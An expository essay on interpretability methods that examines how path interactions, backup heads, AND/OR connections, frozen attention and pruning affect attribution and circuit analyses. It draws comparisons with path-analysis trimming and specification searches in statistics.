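A researcher can test whether two paths in a network interact by patching each path alone, then patching both together, and comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. The joint effect always equals the sum in a linear network, but several kinds of operation in real networks can make them differ.

The simplest interaction between paths comes from a threshold. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x − 1), and two paths each contribute 0.7 to x. Either path alone leaves the unit's output at zero, but together they raise it to 0.4.

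An attention head multiplies a value read from an earlier token by an attention weight, and earlier features can influence both numbers. Suppose the weight is 0.2 and the value is 1 on a comparison prompt, while on the prompt of interest they are 0.8 and 5. The head's output rises from 0.2 to 4, a change of 3.8. Changing only the value would add 0.8, and changing only the weight would add 0.6. The other 2.4 appears only when both change. The weights on all tokens must also sum to one, so a feature that increases attention to one token reduces attention to others.

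Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so the normalised value of each component depends on all the others. Suppose the stream has two components, 3 and 4. Its length is 5, so the second component becomes 4/5 = 0.8 after normalisation. If a researcher removes the first component, the length falls to 4 and the normalised value of the second rises to 1, although the researcher did not change the second component directly.

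### A network with four paths

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network that has two inputs, a and b. Each input adds to the output d directly. Both also feed a middle unit, c, which multiplies them, and the output subtracts the product:

d = a + b − ab

Suppose the baseline is zero and the inputs are a = 2 and b = 1.5, so the output is 0.5. We get the remove-one score by patching one path while the other three carry their actual signals, and the keep-one score by patching the other three and measuring what the remaining path does alone.

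| Path | Remove one | Keep one | Average over contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a→d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b→d | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| a→c→d | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| b→c→d | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Sum | −2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Removing a's path through c makes the product zero and raises the output from 0.5 to 3.5, so the path scores −3. Removing b's path through c has the same effect. The remove-one scores therefore include the product twice and sum to a + b − 2ab. The keep-one scores sum to a + b, because the product is zero whenever one of its two inputs is missing.

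The last column is the Shapley value, which averages a path's effect over every choice of which other paths to patch. With three other paths, there are eight choices. In the four where b's signal reaches c, a's path through c has an effect of −3, and in the other four it has no effect, so the average is −1.5. The paths' Shapley values add up to the true output.

Complete Path Contribution gives the same scores without trying any contexts. As the inputs rise from the baseline, the derivative along a→c→d falls steadily from 0 to −1.5, so its average is −0.75. Multiplying that average by the change in a gives the path's score of −1.5.

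But patching this path alone never changes the output by 1.5. It changes the output by either 3 or 0, depending on another path. The average also changes the ranking by putting a's direct path first, although cutting one of the paths through c would change the output more than any other single cut. Cutting the second path through c afterwards would have no effect.

The two kinds of average can differ. Suppose two paths bring signals of 1 and 0.5 to a unit that computes ReLU(x − 1), so it outputs 0.5. Neither signal alone produces any output, so the Shapley value gives each path 0.25. Path contributions are 0.33 and 0.17, because the first signal grows twice as fast as the second once the unit is active. Both methods give values that add up to the unit's output.

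Liu and colleagues see the path contribution as a representative summary of a path's effects across contexts. Its great advantage is that it takes far less computation than an exact Shapley value, which for one of 16,384 paths would require 2¹⁶³⁸³ contexts, a number with 4,932 digits.

### Contexts in a trained network

To see how much context matters in practice, Liu and colleagues returned to the nearly silent unit in their digit classifier. They took its 100 strongest paths to the score for "3" and measured the effect of patching each one in 3,001 contexts. In one context, the rest of the network ran on the original image. In the other 3,000, they set each of the layer's other 127 units to its baseline value with a probability of 10, 25 or 50 per cent.

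A path's effect varied between contexts, but its contribution followed the patching effect closely. The gap between the two was much smaller than many of the differences between contexts, which is good evidence that the contribution is a fair summary for these paths. However, the contexts changed only signals from other units, not the unit's own remaining paths, so the test could not detect interactions among those paths. Liu and colleagues also averaged the effects over all images of 3s, which would smooth out interactions that vary between images.

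The joint patching tests that confirmed the cancellation in this unit did cover the unit's own paths, and the effects matched the summed contributions. The effects of patching the positive and negative paths also add up to roughly the effect of patching all paths, so there is little net interaction between the two groups.

The joint tests are less informative about single paths, because a group's total can be right even when its members interact strongly. The four-path network would pass these tests perfectly: patching both negative paths raises the output by 3, patching both positive paths lowers it by 3.5, and patching all four lowers it by 0.5. Yet removing one negative path has twice the effect expected from its contribution.

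### Backup behaviour

Researchers often measure a component's importance by ablation, which means replacing its output with zero, an average, or its output on another prompt. When Kevin Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small, other heads, which they called backup name movers, made up for much of the lost effect.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and compared each layer's direct effect on the leading token's score with the effect of ablating the layer. In most cases, ablation lowered the score by less than the direct effect would suggest, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its support for the token. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading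 token's score, also lowered it by less.

At the middle layers, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. If one of these layers directly added 2 to the score, ablating it would lower the score by only about 0.6. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off, but this model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text in several families of models. The repair was partial and, for the same head, varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's score rose after the ablation.

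Some heads in the last layer showed repair even though no later head or MLP could respond. Normalisation explains this. Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and magnifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, to which the head contributes 0.5. Without the head, the score would be 14.5, but if normalisation magnifies the remainder by 2 per cent, the score is 14.79 and the apparent loss is only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation might account for 30 per cent of the repair, and they doubted that a single mechanism could explain the rest.

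Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one. They asked four language models whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the answer. They changed the activations of these core neurons in steps, from their values on one statement to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much selected later components supported the correct answer.

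As the core signal weakened, most of the later components changed roughly in a straight line from the first step, whereas a true backup would do nothing until the signal had weakened enough, and then switch on. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 responded reliably. With a weaker signal, 52 of these opposed the correct answer less, or supported it more, and the other 16 moved the opposite way. Lines fitted to three steps predicted two others with a median error of about 9 per cent of each component's range. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 components counterweights, because they already oppose the core in the intact model, and ablation only removes the signal they were opposing.

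A purely linear network would produce the same straight lines, with a slope equal to the contribution of the paths from the core neuron through the later component to the output. If a neuron adds 2 to the output directly and subtracts 1.4 through a later component, deleting it lowers the output by only 0.6, even though the paths don't interact. Much of what looked like repair may therefore be cancellation.

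The study covers only one kind of question, and the researchers chose components whose weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth. There were also signs of real interaction, since in the models with two core neurons, changing both slightly moved the later components by more than the sum of the separate effects. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, probably because swapping a signal for its opposite need not make the residual stream smaller. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights.

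### AND, OR and additive combinations

Redundancy can also be real. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Removing one rock at a time would therefore identify neither as a cause, because the other would still break the bottle. The same happens in a network if two units can each drive a third to its maximum.

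Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the connections into a unit by whether it needs all of them (AND), needs any one of them (OR), or adds them up. ReLU units can do all of this. Suppose that two paths each carry a signal of 1 and that x is their sum. The following units then all have an output of 1:

| Unit | Remove one path | Keep one path | Path contribution |
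|---|---|---|---|
| AND: ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Additive: x/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The AND unit responds only during the second half of the move from the baseline, and the OR unit only during the first half, so each path gets 0.5 in both cases. Readers therefore can't tell from a ranking by path contribution whether the output needs both paths, either path, or a bit of each, but they can tell from the first two columns. Liu and colleagues' formula, a + b − ab, is an OR when its inputs are 0 or 1.

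Most circuit searches start from the intact network and remove connections that seem not to matter. Chen and colleagues show that such a search keeps AND connections but either misses OR connections or keeps one of them more or less at random. A search that starts from a corrupted input and restores connections has the opposite weakness. Gradient scores taken in the intact network miss OR connections completely, because the unit they feed into is already at its maximum, where its slope is zero.

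Researchers combined removal and restoration searches in GPT-2 small. They labelled a connection AND if only removal found it, OR if only restoration found it, and additive if both did. On the task of naming who receives the drink, removing one OR connection did little damage. Removing two AND connections did little more damage than removing one, while removing two additive connections did considerably more.

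The AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. For example, induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, needed both heads that detect repeated tokens and heads that track the previous token. The strongest path into an AND unit cannot produce the output alone. The OR connections came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as expected of backups. The strongest path into an OR unit can therefore correctly describe how the signal arrives but poorly predict what would happen if that path were removed.

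Thresholds can also mislead someone who follows strong arrows one at a time. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Similarly, suppose unit A raises unit B from 2 to 5, and unit C switches on whenever B is above 1. A affects B and B affects C, but removing A has no effect on C because B would still be above 1.

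Mueller still thinks researchers should keep some of these local links, because they can explain how a feature arises. In an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in the small model Pythia 70M, nothing led into the feature for "the next item". When Mueller traced what caused that feature, rather than what caused the final output, he found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

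### The cost of frozen attention

Attribution graphs avoid much of this difficulty by freezing the attention patterns, but the features that changed those patterns then get no credit. In the earlier example, the weight rose from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value from 1 to 5. With the weight fixed at 0.8, the change in the value gets credit for 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 of the total change of 3.8, including all of the 2.4 that required both changes.

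Arora and colleagues divide the credit for another kind of product equally. In the gated MLPs that many current models use, each unit multiplies two signals, u and v. Multiplying each signal by its gradient would credit each with uv and count the product twice, as the remove-one scores do. Their method halves the gradient, so each signal gets uv/2. This makes the total right and agrees with the Shapley value but, like any average, it doesn't show that the whole product would vanish if either signal were zero.

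Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, acknowledge that for many prompts the missing information makes attribution graphs useless. They propose to explain the attention patterns separately. A head decides where to look by computing a score for each earlier token, which depends on the product of a query from the current token and a key from the earlier one. If we write the query and the key as sums of features, we can multiply out the product:

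(q₁ + q₂)(k₁ + k₂) = q₁k₁ + q₁k₂ + q₂k₁ + q₂k₂

Each term belongs to a pair of features, and the terms add up to the score (in practice there are also terms for biases and for whatever the features don't capture). A researcher can then rank the pairs without dividing the credit within each pair. The method also calculates how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head.

They applied this to the "Aunt Sally" prompt, where the original graph had not shown why Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to "Sally". The relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

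They had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate by attending to "Sally", which would be another case of the hydra effect.

The method also explained how the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph led from the letter "B" in the list of options to the answer "B", which was true but unhelpful because it didn't show why the model chose that option. The new analysis found heads that attend to "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

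These explanations also have limits. A head's attention to one token depends on the scores of all the other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important cases in which a feature drives attention away. They also had to use a different kind of feature. It keeps each edge from passing through long chains of heads, but attributions through MLPs are no longer linear.

Other researchers have studied the same scores without building a full graph. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the low-dimensional signals that components write into tokens and that cause a head to attend to those tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores among interpretable features and calculates how much of each score those features leave unexplained.

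### How large the interactions are

The size of an interaction depends partly on how far the researcher moves the network from its original state. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that activation patching estimates a natural indirect effect, which includes interactions with the states of other components. They prove that the interaction part grows with the distance between the original and patched activations, and is negligible if the model behaves almost linearly between them. It was not negligible in GPT-2 small on the task of naming who receives the drink, where patching missed some components whose importance depended on other components and made some components look more important than they were.

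Linear accounts have done fairly well within the range of activations that ordinary prompts produce. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines that explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variation on steps not used for fitting, depending on the model. The responses levelled off outside the ordinary range of activations. McGrath and colleagues also found that the compensation in Chinchilla was approximately linear. At the best-fitting layer, a linear fit explained 92 per cent of the variance in how later layers' direct effects changed after an ablation.

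In the circuits that Chen and colleagues studied, additive connections contributed much more to the output than AND or OR connections. This supports the linear account, but the number of connections of each kind depended heavily on the search method. One method found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds, while another found mostly additive connections. The labels are also uncertain near the cut-off, because an additive connection that only one of the two searches keeps will look like an AND or an OR. Mueller likewise expects that several causes of the same effect will often add up, which would make each one detectable. He noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model.

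Given these results, path contributions are a reasonable first estimate for moderate changes and for groups of paths. Path contributions are less reliable for predicting the effect of cutting a single path that has a backup or a necessary partner. Interaction can also matter on a given prompt even if it is small on average. In the multiple-choice question, the model could have copied "A" or "C" just as easily as "B", so the paths that carry the letters don't explain the choice. The choice depends on which letter the heads attend to, which a graph with frozen attention does not explain.

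## What is lost when weak paths are dropped

A neural network has too many paths for anyone to read, and even a path model of survey data can have too many to follow easily. Researchers in both fields therefore delete weak paths and use the remaining ones to explain the outcome. Path analysts call this theory trimming, and statisticians have spent decades measuring how often such procedures go wrong.

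### Theory trimming

The analyst usually starts from a just-identified model, which has exactly as many coefficients as there are correlations to explain and so reproduces them perfectly. According to Columbia Public Health's *Path Analysis*, if a coefficient is very small and not statistically significant, the analyst may delete its arrow, refit the model, and keep the smaller version if it doesn't fit significantly worse than the full one. The guide also says that path analysis can test a causal model but should not be used to develop one from data. Trimming comes close to doing so, because the analyst uses the data to choose which arrows to keep.

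Many weak paths can add up to a large effect. Suppose X affects Y directly with a weight of 0.3, and also through forty independent mediators. Every arrow into or out of a mediator has a weight of 0.1, so each indirect path contributes only 0.01, but the forty together contribute 0.4, more than the direct path. In a sample of 200 people, an arrow of 0.1 from X to a mediator would fail to reach significance about seven times in ten. An analyst who tested these arrows one at a time would delete most of them and conclude that the effect was mainly direct.

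The comparison with the full model should expose this mistake, because it tests all the deletions together. Without the forty arrows from X, the diagram implies a correlation of 0.3 between X and Y, when the true figure is 0.7. But the comparison will miss the mistake if the analyst drops the mediators from the diagram altogether and refits the model. The direct arrow then rises to 0.7, which gives the right total effect and a perfect fit but attributes more than half of the effect to the wrong path.

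Significance tests also make many errors when the real links are weak. Cribbie (2000), in *Evaluating the importance of individual parameters in structural equation modeling*, simulated samples of 200 cases in which some pairs of unmeasured variables had a correlation of 0.15 and others had none. Testing each link at the 5 per cent level missed 20 per cent of the real links in a small model and 25 per cent in a larger one. The larger model also had three links whose true value was zero, and in 19 per cent of samples at least one of them tested as significant. Dividing the 5 per cent by the number of tests cut that 19 per cent to 2 per cent, but then the tests missed almost half of the real links. Both models fitted well on average with the superfluous links included, so checking the fit would not have revealed them.

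### Searches that give different answers

Most simulations have studied specification searches, which usually add arrows instead of deleting them. A program calculates how much each missing arrow would improve the fit, adds the best one, and repeats. Robert MacCallum tested such searches in 1986. *Applications of Covariance Structure Modeling in Psychology* (Breckler, 1990) cites his work as evidence that a search may not lead to the model that generated the data, and in some cases is unlikely to. *Can Specification Searches Be Useful for Hypothesis Generation?* (Green and Thompson, 2010) reports that MacCallum's study and later ones found fewer errors when the sample was large, the initial model was nearly right, and the candidate arrows included few irrelevant ones.

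MacCallum, Roznowski and Necowitz followed this up in 1992 with real questionnaire data from 3,694 employees of two hospitals. They treated these employees as the population, ran a search, and noted the first four changes it made to the model. They then drew ten samples at each of eight sizes and repeated the search in every sample. Green and Thompson later rescored the results more leniently, counting each change that matched any of the original four.

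| People in the sample | Searches that made the same four changes (out of 10) | Single changes that matched (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 12 |
| 150 | 0 | 15 |
| 200 | 0 | 16 |
| 250 | 0 | 22 |
| 325 | 1 | 24 |
| 400 | 2 | 26 |
| 800 | 4 | 27 |
| 1,200 | 6 | 33 |

With only ten searches per row, the figures in the middle column are rough. They also measure only whether a search agrees with the one run on the full data. The four changes found in the full data could themselves be wrong, so the rate of correct answers may be lower. Green and Thompson still defend searches as a source of hypotheses. They think samples under about 250 may be too small even for that, but larger ones can be good enough if someone then tests the new model on fresh data.

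Starting with all the arrows and deleting the unhelpful ones is closer to trimming, and it might work better because the first model includes every arrow. *Specification searches in multilevel structural equation modeling* tested this on simulated data about people within groups. The best procedure started from the full model, but even with the largest samples it recovered the true group-level model in fewer than one in five attempts. Most procedures succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time.

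These searches fail partly because they make one change at a time and so miss changes that help only in combination. *Specification Search as a Combinatorial Optimization Problem* (Siemund, 2023) reviews methods that search more widely. In one simulation, tabu search found the true model in every run, while a rival method never found it in more than half of the runs. In another, a genetic algorithm succeeded in 36 to 96 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the settings. The tabu result came from samples of 1,000, which is large for the social sciences, but it suggests that the search, not the data, caused some of the earlier failures.

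Different path diagrams can fit the same data equally well, so a search based on fit cannot choose between them. For example, X→M→Y and X←M→Y imply the same correlations, but X has no effect on Y in the second, so the strongest path from X to Y in the first does not exist there. Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues write in *Using Path Diagrams as a Structural Equation Modelling* that there may be a very large number of equivalent diagrams, and that they can have importantly different implications for policy. One remedy is to report several candidates. Spirtes, Scheines and Glymour (1990) compared three programs on 360 simulated data sets in *Simulation Studies of the Reliability of Computer-Aided Model Specification*. The program that returned a short list of models was more reliable, though less precise, than the two that each returned a single model.

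Researchers often write as if they had not made a selection. Preacher and Merkle (2012) describe an unspoken presumption that model selection is largely free of error. The psychologist David Kenny advises that every change to a model should make theoretical sense, and that a model with many changes should ideally be replicated. But it is easy to find a theoretical reason for a change. Cribbie reports that, in two reviews of published work, 37 studies acknowledged changing their models, and only one rejected a change because it made no theoretical sense.

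### Pruning an attribution graph

The weights in an attribution graph aren't estimated from a sample, so an edge can't look weak merely because the sample was small. But pruning leaves the remaining weights unchanged, so the effect of a deleted path is lost from the graph. In path analysis, refitting the model can move that effect onto the remaining paths.

Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes of their graphs by influence on the output, using absolute values, and keep the most influential until these have 80 per cent of the total. They then rank the edges between the remaining nodes and keep the most influential until these have 98 per cent of the total. The 98 per cent is a share of the influence in the reduced graph, not the original one.

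Neither number is a share of the output. Suppose one feature adds 3.8 to a score, another subtracts 4.2, and twenty weak features add 0.1 each. The absolute contributions sum to 10, and the two strong features account for 80 per cent of that, so a cutoff of 0.8 keeps them and drops the rest. All the features together raise the score by 1.6, but the pruned graph implies that they lower it by 0.4.

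In this simple case, where every feature feeds the output directly, the cutoff limits the dropped contributions to 20 per cent of the gross effect. As a share of the net effect, the limit is 20 per cent times the cancellation ratio. If all contributions have the same sign, the ratio is 1 and pruning loses at most 20 per cent of the net effect. In the example the ratio is 6.25, so the limit is 125 per cent, and the actual loss reaches it. The same cutoff can therefore be safe on one prompt and misleading on another, and the absolute values alone aren't enough to tell which.

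Graphs with several layers have no such simple limit. The ranking rescales the edges at every node and counts a path's influence toward every node on it, so the total being divided includes some of the same influence more than once.

Other researchers remove every edge whose absolute size is below a small fixed threshold. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) does this to attribution graphs for Gemma-3-4B, a model that takes both images and text, and human experts then group the remaining features into a circuit. The threshold doesn't limit the total loss, because any number of edges can fall just below it. In the example above, a threshold of 0.15 would remove all twenty weak features, and would still remove them all if there were two hundred. Yang and colleagues check their circuits by changing features and inspecting the model's answers, but they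 do this in the replacement model, so the checks cannot show where that model differs from the original.

### How much the strongest paths cover

How much pruning loses depends on how concentrated the contributions are. The best evidence that they are concentrated comes from Liu and colleagues, who ranked all the paths in a digit classifier with three hidden layers and added up contributions from the top until they reached half of the change in the output. This took less than 0.1 per cent of the paths, compared with around 1 per cent of the edges in a layer or close to 10 per cent of the units.

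By this measure, the computation is much sparser in paths than in units. But the network has 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1 per cent of them could be as many as 1.6 million, while 10 per cent of a layer of 128 units is about 13. An explanation based on paths would therefore contain too many of them for anyone to read.

The percentage is also low partly because the number of paths multiplies with each layer. If we choose 13 units in each of the three hidden layers, about 1.7 million paths (784 × 13 × 13 × 13) run only through these units, which is again about 0.1 per cent of the total. These would not be the same paths that Liu and colleagues found, and they need not cover half of the output, so counting alone doesn't explain the result. Still, percentages this small are easy to reach in a deep network. Many paths also contribute nothing on a given image, because with a black baseline every path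 from a black pixel scores exactly zero.

Coverage keeps the signs of the contributions, so adding paths can lower it as well as raise it. In the system with X, A, B and Y, coverage is 257 per cent for the strongest path, 64 per cent for the two strongest and 100 per cent for all three. A set of paths that covers half of the output may leave out others whose contributions are large but cancel each other.

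Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for the nearly silent unit in the classifier, using the pattern of its contributions across image classes and output scores. To reproduce this pattern closely (a cosine similarity of 0.9), the fraction of paths they needed was about 100 times smaller than the fraction of units in the next layer. But the unit has 128 times as many paths as there are units in that layer, so they needed roughly the same number of each.

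The model of the mouse retina provides stronger support for tracing a few paths. Liu and colleagues calculated one nerve cell's receptive field at the moment its firing peaked. The receptive field is a map of how the cell's response would change with light at each point of the film. The sum of three of the 256 paths had a correlation of 0.95 with this map. They also report that a single path approximates the receptive field of a ganglion cell.

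This result is limited to one cell at one moment. Correlation ignores size, so three paths could match the map's shape well and still add up to much more or much less than the full response. Each path also combines all the positions in two channels, which makes it much coarser than a path through single units.

When Liu and colleagues looked at the same cell over time, they needed more paths. They used principal component analysis to find groups of paths whose contributions rise and fall together. The first four groups accounted for 88 per cent of the variance in the path contributions, but they contained 15, 45, 59 and 70 paths, even after the researchers left out the smallest contributions. Across all 36 cells, the first four groups accounted for a median of 82 per cent of the variance.

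### Following the strongest edge at each step

Pruning too early can lose even the strongest path. Suppose X feeds A with weight 3 and B with weight 2, A feeds the output with weight 1, and B feeds it with weight 4. Keeping only the strongest edge from X leaves the path through A, whose weights multiply to 3, and drops the path through B, whose weights multiply to 8.

The same mistake is common in the digit classifier. At the rates Liu and colleagues measured, a search through the strongest units would have to list about a million paths to recover the top 100, and a search through the strongest edges about 10,000, which is still far more than anyone would follow by hand. The exact search described earlier avoids this problem.

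Researchers who follow the thickest lines through an attribution graph do a similar search and usually keep only a few candidates. The influence ranking makes them somewhat less likely to miss the strongest path, because a node's score includes everything between that node and the output. In the small example, it would rank B above A as long as both edges into the output were compared (4 × 2 against 1 × 3 when X is 1). But nobody has measured how often researchers miss the strongest path when reading these graphs, and the figures for the digit classifier may not apply to graphs of language models.

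### Testing what remains

A pruned account needs a test that doesn't depend on the scores used for pruning. When Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small names the person who receives the drink, they proposed three criteria for a circuit:

- Faithfulness: the circuit alone performs the task about as well as the whole model.
- Completeness: removing any group of components from the circuit has about the same effect as removing that group from the whole model.
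- Minimality: the circuit has no superfluous parts, so for each component there is some situation in which removing it matters.

This completeness is different from the property of the same name that makes path contributions add up to the output change. It is also harder to achieve than faithfulness. In the earlier network where h₁ and h₂ copy the same input, a circuit with only h₁ is faithful but not complete, because removing h₁ changes the circuit's answer but not the network's. Pruning any backup causes the same failure. Checking completeness fully would mean testing every group of components. A circuit with 26 components has about 67 million groups, so researchers test a selection.

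Some researchers set a pass mark for faithfulness. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, divide the circuit's accuracy by the model's and call the circuit sufficient if the ratio is above 0.9. They acknowledge that using the same ablation experiments to find and validate a circuit risks circularity. Breckler objected to the equivalent practice in psychology, where researchers changed a model to fit some data and then judged it by its fit to the same data. Testing a circuit on new prompts, with a different kind of intervention, would reduce the problem.

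A circuit's score also depends on how the researcher treats the components outside it. Suppose a model's score for the right answer is 4, of which the circuit contributes 1 and the other components contribute a constant 3 on every prompt. If the researcher sets the other components to zero, the circuit reaches 25 per cent of the model's score. If the researcher sets them to their average values, it reaches 100 per cent. Both results are valid, because using zeros tests whether the circuit produces the whole score, while using averages tests whether it produces the part that varies between prompts.

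Joseph Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that the faithfulness scores of published circuits changed considerably with details of the ablation, such as whether researchers removed whole components or only the edges between them, and what they put in place of the removed values. A claim that a circuit "recovers 90 per cent of performance" therefore means little without a description of the ablation.

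### Would the same circuit appear again?

Researchers can repeat MacCallum's exercise on a network by drawing new prompts instead of new employees. The weights are known and stay the same, but the average contributions depend on the prompts, so a component near the cutoff may be in one circuit and not in the next. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested a popular gradient-based method of finding circuits by resampling the inputs, paraphrasing the prompts and varying the settings. They found that the resulting circuits differed substantially.

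The rankings of Liu and colleagues were more stable, at least when the network and the images stayed the same. For the digit classifier, they compared the top 10, 100 and 1,000 paths found by averaging over 64 points between baseline and image with those found using 512 points. On the vast majority of images, more than 90 per cent of the paths were the same. In the retina model, the ten strongest paths for every cell were identical with 4 points or 128. These checks rule out numerical error as an important cause of instability, but they don't test how stable the rankings are on new data.

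They also retrained the retina model from different random starting weights. For the cell they had studied most closely, the paths' contributions changed over time in very similar ways in both models (a similarity of 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.03 when they shifted one of the recordings in time). The leading group of paths also reproduced the cell's receptive field equally well in both. But the hidden channels were numbered differently in the two models, so they used a measure that compares the two sets of paths as a whole. The high similarity therefore doesn't establish that the strongest path in one model corresponds to the strongest path in the other.
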